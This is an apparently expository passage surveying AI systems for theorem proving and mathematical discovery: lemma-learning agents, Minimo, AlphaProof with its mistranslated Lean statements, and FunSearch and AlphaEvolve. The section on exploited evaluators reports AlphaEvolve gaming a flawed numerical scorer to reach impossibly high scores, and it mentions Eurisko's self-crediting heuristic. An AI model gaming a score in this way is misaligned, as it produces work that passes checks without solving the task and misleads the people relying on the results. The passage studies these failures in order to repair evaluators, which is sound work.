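Thm1 is familiar. Thm2 looks like Ax2 with an extra assumption D, and Ota and colleagues say that its usefulness isn't obvious at first glance. The D leaves a place for an assumption that a proof will need later. For example, the proof Ax1 Thm1 Thm2 MP Ax2 MP MP uses both theorems. Applying Thm2 to Thm1 gives D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)). Ax2 turns this into (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)). If D is A, the first half is an instance of Ax1, and modus ponens then gives the second half, which is the theorem being proved.

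Another odd-looking lemma, Thm4, is (¬A → ¬(B → (C → B))) → A. The part B → (C → B) is Ax1, which is always true, so its negation is always false. The lemma therefore means that if ¬A implies something false, then A is true. This is proof by contradiction, with a negated axiom where a person would write ⊥. A reader who notices this can predict where the lemma will help, so people can interpret at least some of the agent's stranger lemmas.

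### Minimo, which writes its own conjectures

Ota and colleagues' agent aims only at theorems it has already reached. Minimo, an earlier system by Poesia and colleagues, writes new conjectures and then tries to prove them. It also starts from axioms alone, in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory (the study of operations that can be undone).

Minimo uses one small language model both to write conjectures and to guide the search for proofs. The model starts with random weights and would write nonsense on its own, so another program works out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the model chooses only among those. Its conjectures are therefore always meaningful, though often false. Minimo measures a conjecture's difficulty by how unlikely the current model was to choose the steps of the proof it found. It labels the least likely 10% of proofs "hard" and trains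 the model to write more statements like the ones they prove. As the model improves, a statement has to be more difficult to count as hard.

Minimo can prove only about 10–20% of its first conjectures, so it also uses hindsight relabelling, which treats statements it proved during a failed attempt as if they had been the goal. For example, it may conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0, fail, and prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. When Poesia and colleagues turned relabelling off, the conjectures stopped getting harder, and many of those in arithmetic were 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions added.

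With relabelling, Minimo became better at problems it had never trained on, taken from Kleene's book and a teaching game about the natural numbers. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. Its proof took 12 steps in the main case, compared with 7 in a human proof.

However, Minimo never adds to its library, so every proof starts from the axioms. Poesia and colleagues found that it mostly made conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, where multiplying by e changes nothing, the conjecture with the longest proof by the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Its proof takes nine steps, but the conjecture reduces to e² = e. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the same tendency towards artificially complex theorems in other systems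 that write their own problems, and proposes choosing conjectures partly for their variety.

Ota and colleagues avoid some of this with their generality test, which would remove many padded versions of simple theorems. Their stored lemmas also let later proofs become deeper without requiring longer statements.

### Checking that a library is really reused

A system with a library can improve for reasons unrelated to the library. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) examines LEGO-Prover, which uses language models to turn natural-language proofs into formal ones and stores lemmas as it goes. The paper distinguishes use, where a lemma appears in one proof, from reuse, where it appears in at least two.

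With GPT-4o-mini, the prompts for successful attempts contained 583 different stored lemmas. The proofs cited 47 of them by name, but only one was cited in more than one proof. Many of the lemmas were too specialised. One, for example, gives a formula for the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all k below n. It is true and was helpful once, but few other problems would need it.

LEGO-Prover also cost much more to run than a simpler method without a library. With the model o3-mini, it solved 27.8% of a sample of problems, while the simpler method solved 19.4% at one-thirteenth of the cost. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues limited LEGO-Prover to about the same budget as the simpler method, it solved 15.3%. They tried five models, and LEGO-Prover kept a clear advantage at equal cost only with Llama 3.1.

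By this standard, the lemmas of Ota and colleagues do better, since Thm1, Thm2 and Thm3 (the rule for chaining implications) each appear in two of the three GPT-5 proofs described in detail. But those three proofs are selected examples. A stronger test would count reuse across all the proofs and give the models without lemmas the same amount of computation.

### When a new concept pays for itself

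Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new basic concepts, as opposed to recombining old ones, the *vocabulary gap*. They give two conditions that a useful new concept should meet, for a given set of tasks and a limit on search:

1. *Amortised compression.* The solutions are shorter in total with the concept than without it, even after adding the cost of describing it. Barkeshli and colleagues' formula for the worth of an abstraction applies the same test.
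2. *Feasibility extension.* Some tasks that were out of reach within the search limit become solvable.

Suppose search stops after seven actions, and a new lemma takes five actions to prove. Three theorems each take seven actions without the lemma and three with it. Including the lemma's own proof, the total falls from 21 to 5 + 9 = 14, so the lemma meets the first condition. A fourth theorem takes nine actions without the lemma, which exceeds the search limit, and five with it. The lemma makes this theorem solvable, so it meets the second condition too.

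The conditions need a small correction because Cao and Yang give an unsolved task an infinite length. Once the sum includes the fourth theorem, the total without the lemma is infinite, so any lemma that makes all the tasks solvable passes the compression test, however much length it adds. To avoid this, the example sums only the tasks that were solvable without the lemma.

Some systems use compression directly. Wernhard (2026) generates theorems from axioms without a goal and makes lemmas by compressing sets of proofs, so that a repeated part needs to appear only once. In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to pick out reusable theorems from existing proofs. Ota and colleagues measure neither of Cao and Yang's conditions, but their two tests are reasonable stand-ins because a general lemma can apply to many tasks, and one that is hard to reprove may bring other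 theorems within reach.

Both conditions require someone to fix a set of tasks first, which leads back to Cao and Yang's *verifier gap*. In the deeper form from the previous section, nobody can yet state the tasks that would show a concept's value. In a milder form, people know what would count as success but must wait for the results, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the meantime, a system can use a stand-in such as compression, but it has to correct the stand-in against real results. Otherwise it may learn to satisfy only the stand-in, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic did.

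Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels of independence. DreamCoder and Stitch are on the third level. They extract reusable functions from computer programs, while people supply the tasks and the standard of success. The agent of Ota and colleagues seems to belong on this level too. Cao and Yang know of no system that clearly reaches the fourth level, where a system would also revise its own standards.

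### Is propositional logic too small a test?

The search is small in the first generation. With three axioms and at most seven actions, only 471 sequences could end with a single formula on the stack, and the agent makes 204,800 attempts. Discher (2022), in *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project*, searched a similar system exhaustively and found 59 essentially different results with proofs of up to seven steps. If the number is similar here, the 20 lemmas chosen in the first generation are about a third of all the results the agent could find.

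Even in the last generation, with 38 lemmas available, only about 14 million sequences are possible. Discher's program went through 25.6 million candidate proofs in 52 minutes on an old home computer. A plain search of this kind, given the same lemmas, would be a useful baseline for the trained network.

The setting isn't trivial, though. Discher's search covered proofs of up to 29 steps, and the last stage alone took more than 17 days, most of it spent removing special cases. The shortest known proofs of some standard theorems have hundreds of steps, so a search that never stores lemmas is very unlikely to find them. *Lemmas* (2023) reports that machine-generated lemmas improved several automatic provers, in proof systems that use the same matching step as MP here, and led to the solution of a problem that every program had failed to solve for twenty years. Together with the GPT-5 examples,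 these results are fairly good evidence that useful lemmas can come from search alone.

It is much weaker evidence about concepts. The symbols → and ⊥ are already enough to state every claim in propositional logic, so a new lemma can shorten proofs but can't make it possible to ask a new question. People can also test any formula without a proof by trying every combination of true and false for its variables. Kleene's problems have at most three variables, so this takes at most eight combinations. The deeper form of the verifier gap therefore doesn't arise.

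Ota and colleagues say the next steps could be set theory or first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Either would be a more demanding test if the agent could also store definitions. In arithmetic, for example, the agent might define the primes long before it proved anything using them. A rule that keeps only theorems that are hard for the agent to prove again would give it no reason to keep that definition.

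## AlphaProof and the translation of human problems into Lean

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. It became known for solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The agents in the previous section chose their own theorems, but AlphaProof's problems come from outside, so a person or a program first has to turn each one into a formal statement. The kernel checks the proof against that statement and has no access to the original problem, so it can't check whether the two match.

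### Search, training and variants

AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. A position is Lean's current list of assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser, describes the search as similar to AlphaZero's. A neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search uses its output to select which lines to explore further.

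A tactic, unlike a move in chess, can split one goal into several that all need a proof. Induction, for example, leaves one goal for the number 0 and another for the step from n to n + 1. The search gives such a split the value of its hardest part, so an easy first case doesn't raise the value of a split whose second case is hopeless.

To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about a million natural-language problems into Lean (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translations and learned from each proof that Lean accepted. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million translated statements, an average of about 80 per problem.

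Many of the translations were probably unfaithful. According to a summary of the *Nature* paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, on the DAIR.AI Academy site, the translator was right on its first attempt for 60% of representative IMO problems. Mistranslated problems can still be used for training, because each is a definite statement and a checked proof of it is a correct example of reasoning. The mistake only matters when somebody wants the answer to the original problem.

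AlphaProof also trains while working on a hard problem. It generates variants of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from the results until it can solve the original. Lecture slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai list simplifications, generalisations and related lemmas among these variants. IMO 2024 Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. A natural simplification of this problem is to consider only whole numbers α. The sum is then α·n(n + 1)/2, which n divides exactly when α(n + 1)/2 is a whole number. Taking n = 2 shows that α must be even, and every even α works. The full problem has the same answer, so solving the variant suggests what to prove.

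### The 2024 Olympiad

People translated all six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind reports that one problem took minutes and others up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Together, the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which is in the silver-medal range and one point below gold.

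A version of Gemini has since surpassed that result. Boulay and colleagues note that it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 contest, working faster and mainly in English. A system that reads and writes English can skip the translation into Lean, but Lean's kernel can't check its proofs without a formal statement of the problem.

In a forum thread from the day of the announcement, Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, confirmed that AlphaProof received statements of roughly this form:

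```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

The set contains every α that meets the condition, the underscore is a blank for the answer, and `sorry` stands where the proof will go. The kernel would accept a copy of the set on the left as the answer, even though the theorem would then claim only that a set equals itself. For the problems that needed an answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, produced hundreds of candidates, and the right one was always among them. This account comes from a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a later thread that Wieser (2025) opened.

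### Statements that compile and ask something else

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, collected mistranslations from five published sets of Lean problems. One problem, number 5164 in a set called FormalMath, compares two sets of numbers. M contains a² + 1 for every positive integer a, and N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive integer b. The task is to show that M is a proper part of N. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so the claim is true. The Lean version looks like a symbol-by-symbol copy:

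```
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
  {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5} := by
  sorry
```

The natural numbers, ℕ, include no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction on ℕ to give 0 when the second number is larger than the first. For example, 1 − 4 is 0.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | The same expression in ℕ |
|---|---|---|
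| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}. It lacks the 2 that M contains, so the formal statement is false. The inclusion is reversed, and N is a proper subset of M.

Another FormalMath problem becomes trivially true when translated into Lean. It concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The first three terms are 2, 2 and 6, which are divisible by 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The Lean version omits "positive", so the assumption also covers n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty list of divisors, whose sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can satisfy the assumption, because it requires 0 = 1. Lean will therefore accept a short proof of any conclusion from it, including the false claim that n² divides a_n.

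A missing assumption can also make a statement false. One problem was to prove that pairs of 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early version omitted the assumption that the points are distinct. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint.

Division by zero causes similar trouble, because Lean sets x/0 = 0. The claim that 1/x is never 0, which is true on paper, is false in Lean unless the statement excludes x = 0.

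Some translations are sensible theorems but differ from the original problem. A 1981 IMO problem requires the value of f(4, 1981), but a widely used Lean version requires only a rule connecting successive values of f. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI system Aristotle solved it without human help, but the Lean statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial.

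Choosing the wrong definition has the same effect. *Automated Formalization via Conceptual Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), by Lu, Du and colleagues, gives the example of "neighbourhood", which has different formal definitions in different branches of mathematics. They built an index linking more than 1,000 everyday mathematical concepts to 26,000 Mathlib definitions, so that a translator can look up the candidates. Translators scored 29.9% higher on average with the index than without it. However, a language model awarded those scores after another model had translated the Lean back into English, and such scores can be far too generous.

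### How often translation goes wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared an automatic judge of this kind with human experts. It used miniF2F, a standard set of 488 contest problems, and two specialised translators, Herald and Kimina. The table gives the share of the 244 test problems that each translator translated correctly, according to each judge. With 128 attempts, a translator could produce new translations until the automatic judge accepted one.

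| Translator | Attempts | Automatic judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the automatic judge was stricter than the experts, but with 128 it was much more lenient. The likely reason is that each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a bad translation by mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts only 5% of bad translations, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 independent bad attempts is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or more than 99%.

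The general-purpose model o4-mini, which stopped at its first translation that compiled, translated 46.3% of the same problems correctly. Kimina's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 75.4% when Ospanov and colleagues restored the original contest wording, which often leaves the solver to find the answer.

These errors multiply when a system has to translate a problem and then prove it. With published accuracies of 97% for translating and 70.8% for proving, the expected combined rate is about 69%. When experts compared each proved theorem with the original problem, the actual rate was 34.8%. Part of the gap came from bad translations, and the rest came from miniF2F itself. Many of its official Lean statements were easier than the original problems, so a prover that did well on them did worse on faithful versions.

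Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements in miniF2F, including 16 that were impossible to prove. In a wider audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 13 versions of five problem sets with programs that look for known hazards, such as unguarded division. The programs gave 4,833 warnings and could certify 398 of them as real faults. Half of the certified faults are in one set, ProverBench, whose files contain axioms that a solver could cite instead of proving anything. The counts aren't error rates, because the versions overlap and one statement can cause several warnings. The programs also miss any mistranslation that produces a reasonable-looking theorem.

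Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements that were impossible to prove, one prover went from solving none of them to solving three, and another went from none to two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores on another set.

### Remedies and what they miss

A person who knows both the mathematics and Lean can compare the two statements directly. Other methods are judged against this comparison, but experts make mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) describes a human-written translation that turned √11 into 11 and "degree at most 80" into "degree less than 80". The later audit certified eight faults even in the version of miniF2F that Ospanov and colleagues had corrected by hand.

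Reviewers can also object to a sound statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the translation of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a space V is finite-dimensional, and they say the result can fail without it. The exercise asks for a subspace of V that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as V. Any complement of the null space has both properties, and every subspace has a complement if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Mathlib does. The Lean statement is therefore true, and it is more general than the exercise.

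Writing a proof often reveals mistakes in a formal statement that reading it doesn't. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 IMO problems, wrote in Wieser's thread that formal statements without solutions have a significant chance of containing errors that a formal solution would have exposed. A suspiciously easy proof, as with Erdős Problem 124, is also a warning that the formal statement may be wrong.

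Translating the Lean statement back into English takes less work. One model does this without seeing the original problem, and another compares the two English versions. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can hide errors. In the example about M and N, most readers, human or machine, would translate `b^2 - 4 * b + 5` back as b² − 4b + 5, exactly as in the original problem, because the error lies in what the minus sign means in ℕ. *FormalRx* instead sorts errors into 28 categories, so that a reviewer learns what kind of error there may be, as well as whether there is one.

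A model can also compare the English and Lean statements directly. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which statements an expert should reread, but not for approving statements.

Test consequences work like the tests programmers write for software. For the two sets, one test is that N contains 2, since b = 1 gives 1 − 4 + 5 = 2. The Lean version fails this test. For the sequence problem, one test is that at least one sequence satisfies the assumption, and this test also fails. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale, with 706 test theorems for roughly 180 problems, reviewed by five mathematicians. Of the 706 theorems, 513 are "forward" tests and 193 are "backward" tests.

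Testing in both directions makes sense because neither direction is enough alone. A false translation passes every test of the form "the translation implies C", because a false statement implies everything, and a trivially true translation passes every test of the form "K implies the translation". No matter how many tests there are, they only cover the mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

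The remaining method is to translate a problem twice and prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Without restrictions on the proof, this check is very weak, because any two true statements are logically equivalent, even "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem. The check is informative only if the proof is limited to simple steps, such as rearranging terms or unfolding a definition, but then it rejects some good translations. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention two definitions of a "perfect set" that mathematicians use interchangeably, although Lean needs a separate proof that they agree. The check also passes if both translators make the same mistake, such as choosing ℕ.

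For a single important theorem, people can combine all of these methods. For 80 million training statements, they can't.

### The machine-made parts of AlphaProof's output

AlphaProof's Olympiad theorems contain no machine-made definitions, because people wrote the statements using terms from Mathlib. AlphaProof generated variants for training, but these are also about existing concepts. Its output is mostly at the mildest level described in the first section, where the machine supplies only the proof steps. The network's learned preferences about which tactics to try and which positions look promising are also machine-made, but they don't appear in the finished proof.

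Those steps can be strange. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician and Lean expert, described the opening of the Problem 2 proof in the same thread. The proof begins by induction on the number 12, which it writes as 10 + 2. The solution is all inside the base case, and the induction step is trivial because it only has to prove what it already assumes. A person would leave the induction out. Kevin Lacker, another participant, compared it to the pointless moves that the Go program AlphaGo made once it was winning. A useless step doesn't make a proof invalid, so rewarding a system only for valid proofs does little to discourage such steps. People wrote the explanatory comments in the published proofs.

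Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took the odd syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. Morrison still expected mathematicians to find such a system useful. A researcher often suspects that a small lemma is true and would help with a larger problem, and reliable confirmation is valuable even if nobody can follow the proof. But a researcher who can't follow the proof also can't notice halfway through that it concerns a slightly different lemma, so the formal statement has to be right from the start.

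## Directing FunSearch and AlphaEvolve through a scoring program

In many problems the goal is to find the largest or smallest object of some kind, and a short program can give any candidate a numerical score, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses such a program as its evaluator. A person writes the evaluator, a language model writes programs that produce candidates, and the scores determine which programs the model is given to modify next. AlphaEvolve, its successor, works in the same way on a larger scale. A mistake in the evaluator can misdirect the search in either system, much as a mistranslated formal statement misdirects AlphaProof.

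### Cap sets and the search loop

A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Addition works position by position and keeps only the remainder after division by 3. In dimension 2 (n = 2), the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set, and no larger one exists. The vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) can't all belong to the same cap set, because each position adds up to 3, which leaves remainder 0. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112.

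In FunSearch, the language model writes only the function that assigns each vector a priority. People supply the rest of the program, a fixed skeleton that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that doesn't complete a forbidden triple.

A small case shows how much depends on that function. Suppose that in dimension 3 every vector has the same priority, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking vectors in numerical order. It collects the eight vectors that contain no 2, and then it is stuck. For example, it can't add (0, 2, 1), which adds up to zero with (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The largest cap set in dimension 3 has nine vectors, and this function finds one:

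```
def priority(v):
    x, y, z = v
    return 1 if z == (x*x + y*y) % 3 else 0
```

Here `% 3` takes the remainder after division by 3. Nine vectors get priority 1, one for each choice of x and y, and no three of them add up to zero. A person can find this function by hand, but FunSearch looks for such functions in dimensions where nobody knows the best answer. It works as follows:

1. A person writes the evaluator, the skeleton and a trivial first priority function. The evaluator's score is the size of the cap set.
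2. FunSearch selects two functions, favouring high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score, followed by the first line of a third function. The language model writes the rest of the third.
3. The evaluator runs the new function. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set.
4. Otherwise, FunSearch stores the function with its score and returns to step 2.

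FunSearch keeps its functions in separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Every four hours it empties the half of the groups whose best scores are lowest and restarts each with the best function from a surviving group. Among functions with identical scores, it favours shorter ones. The experiments used about a million samples from Codey, a language model for code that had no extra training on these problems.

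In 2023, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, larger than any previously known. Giving every vector equal priority would have produced only 2⁸ = 256. Only 4 of 140 runs found the set, but the result is easy to check. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer can confirm for all 130,816 pairs that this third vector is not in the set.

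### What people learned from the code

A list of 512 vectors is hard to interpret, but the function that generated it gave one clue to its structure. The priority the function assigns to a vector depends on whether the same entry appears at matching positions counted from the front and the back. The researchers simplified the code and used it to work out an explicit construction by hand. This construction shares some properties with the known cap set of 112 vectors in dimension 6.

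Reading the code was more useful in a related problem, which asks how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension increases. If the largest cap set in dimension n has c vectors, its growth rate is c^(1/n). A cap set of 4 vectors in dimension 2 gives a rate of 2, and one of 512 vectors in dimension 8 gives about 2.18. The capacity is the smallest number that no dimension's rate exceeds. Mathematicians had shown it lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. The lower bound came from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

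FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Its priority function handled the 12 positions in four groups of three. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then checked the set itself and found that rotating the three entries within any group leaves the set unchanged. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of rotations, so one vector can determine up to 80 others.

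They used this symmetry to restrict the next search to symmetric sets, and the smaller search space allowed longer vectors. A set with 15 entries per vector raised the bound to about 2.2195, and one with 24 entries raised it to 2.2202. The last set contains 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it has only a few lines. The restriction could have excluded better asymmetric sets, and the new bound is still far from 2.756. Even so, people stated a pattern in the machine's program, confirmed it and used it to get a better result. They could not do all of this with most of the machine-made lemmas in the earlier sections.

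FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. Several of these rules share a strategy that is easy to describe. They put an item in the fullest bin that has room only if the item nearly fills it, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left. This avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fit.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

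FunSearch changes one function of up to about 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred. It also needs thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested it on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They used it in two ways:

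- In search mode, the model writes a program that itself searches for a good object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best object so far. One slow call to the model can therefore lead to millions of cheap trials.
- In generalizer mode, the model writes one program that has to work for every size of the problem, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Most improvements were small. In dimension 11, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, when the record had been 592. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, told Quanta that an expert might have obtained any one result in a few months, whereas the team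 took a day or two per problem, often outside its own fields. Georgiev and colleagues think the system is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new idea.

Generalizer mode produced some results that go beyond the sizes tested. One problem asks for a small set of points, with coordinates modulo a prime p, that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve wrote a program for primes that leave remainder 1 after division by 4. Deep Think, a version of Gemini for long reasoning, derived a formula for the size of the set:

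p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points. The team compared such formulas with actual counts for several primes, and AlphaProof turned the natural-language proof into a Lean proof. The proof covers infinitely many primes, while the evaluator had tested the construction on only a limited list. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory, and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

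Most mathematicians have not had access to AlphaEvolve. Gibney (2025), in *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, reported that DeepMind considered it too resource-intensive to offer freely, and in April 2026 Quanta Magazine still described it as unavailable to the public. Other groups have written similar open-source systems.

### How much hints changed the results

The evaluator specifies what counts as success, but the prompt also steers the search. In one test, AlphaEvolve searched for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on never goes above 2 or below −2. It reached 200 terms before progress slowed. When the prompt suggested a multiplicative pattern, in which, for example, the 15th term is the product of the 3rd and the 5th, it reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

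In another problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} gives all the differences from 1 to 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better, so this set scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record was 2.6571, with 128 numbers covering every difference up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat that record alone. It reached 2.6390 after the team supplied code for Singer difference sets, a known construction, so the central concept behind the improvement came from people.

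A hint could help without containing a method. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to leave out as many of the q² points of a finite plane as possible while keeping a certain property. Without hints, it left out on the order of q log q points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found several ways. For q = 10,201, that is about a million points instead of roughly 94,000, ignoring constant factors.

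Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem, so it is hard to tell from the 67 results what the system can do alone. But some of the results came without human advice. For example, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from about 1.0598 to 1.1219 for a problem comparing the number of sums and differences in a set of integers.

### Exploited evaluators and how to repair them

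The first problem the team tried required a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays large relative to its total area. The evaluator estimated the areas numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates to get impossibly high scores.

The search keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not it solves the problem, as happened with Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic. For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 from its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 1 and a true area of 0.

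For a future attempt, Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions, which are flat on intervals of a fixed width. The area is then an ordinary sum. The overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so its highest and lowest values always occur at whole-step shifts, and the evaluator only has to check finitely many of them. This restriction worked on several similar problems, in one case lowering an upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032, but the team reports no corrected result for the original problem.

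An evaluator has a similar weakness if it tests a condition only at selected points when the condition must hold everywhere. For example, the function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.7) is positive at every whole number but negative between 0.3 and 0.7, so an evaluator that tests only whole numbers would wrongly accept it as positive everywhere.

Rounding is a separate source of error. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives a tiny positive number instead of 0. This matters when a score depends on whether a value is positive or negative. In one such problem, the evaluator had to find the last point where a function changes sign. The team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they needed extended precision and exact fractions even to define the evaluator. Exact fractions remove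 rounding errors, but they don't reveal what happens at untested points. An exact test of (x − 0.3)(x − 0.7) at whole numbers would still miss that it is negative between 0.3 and 0.7.

Another remedy is to search with approximate numbers and prove the result afterwards. For the 593 spheres, the evaluator added up their overlaps. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby. But the team accepted some new arrangements of points on a sphere when their error was below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof for later, so those results are candidates rather than theorems.

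An accurate score can still mislead people when it measures particular cases but their question is about arbitrarily large ones. In one problem, the aim was to find sets of N numbers, modulo a prime p, with few different sums and few different products. A known construction gives about N^(3/2) of each. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The researchers analysed how these sets were constructed and concluded that the advantage came from their relatively small size and would become negligible as the primes grew. The better scores therefore did not show that 3/2 is the wrong exponent for large primes.

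Lean's kernel also leaves some gaps, but it is one small program that checks every proof. An evaluator is usually new code for one problem, so each evaluator needs its own review.

### How readable the programs are

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be easier to interpret than a bare list of numbers. Code is also easier to examine than the weights of a neural network, because its operations have names and a reader can run one part alone, delete a line or try a different n. But several features of FunSearch kept its programs readable. The skeleton limited what the model wrote, the selection favoured short functions, and the model had learned from code written by people.

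AlphaEvolve's search mode loses much of this. Georgiev and colleagues say that its programs aren't easy to interpret. One problem was to spread points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The programs often handled small numbers of points case by case and then ran an optimisation procedure, which could be long and obscure. Hints asking for shorter procedures helped. But even when the procedure is clear, a reader who understands every line may learn only that the program moved the points around until the score stopped improving.

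Sometimes the object is informative even though the program isn't. In a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, the team thought it knew exactly which constants make a certain inequality true, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that more constants work. The researchers looked at the polynomials it had found and realized that one of their own limiting cases was impossible, because it needed an odd number of real, non-zero roots of equal size to add up to zero. (For example, three numbers that are each 1 or −1 always have an odd sum.) They conjectured two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

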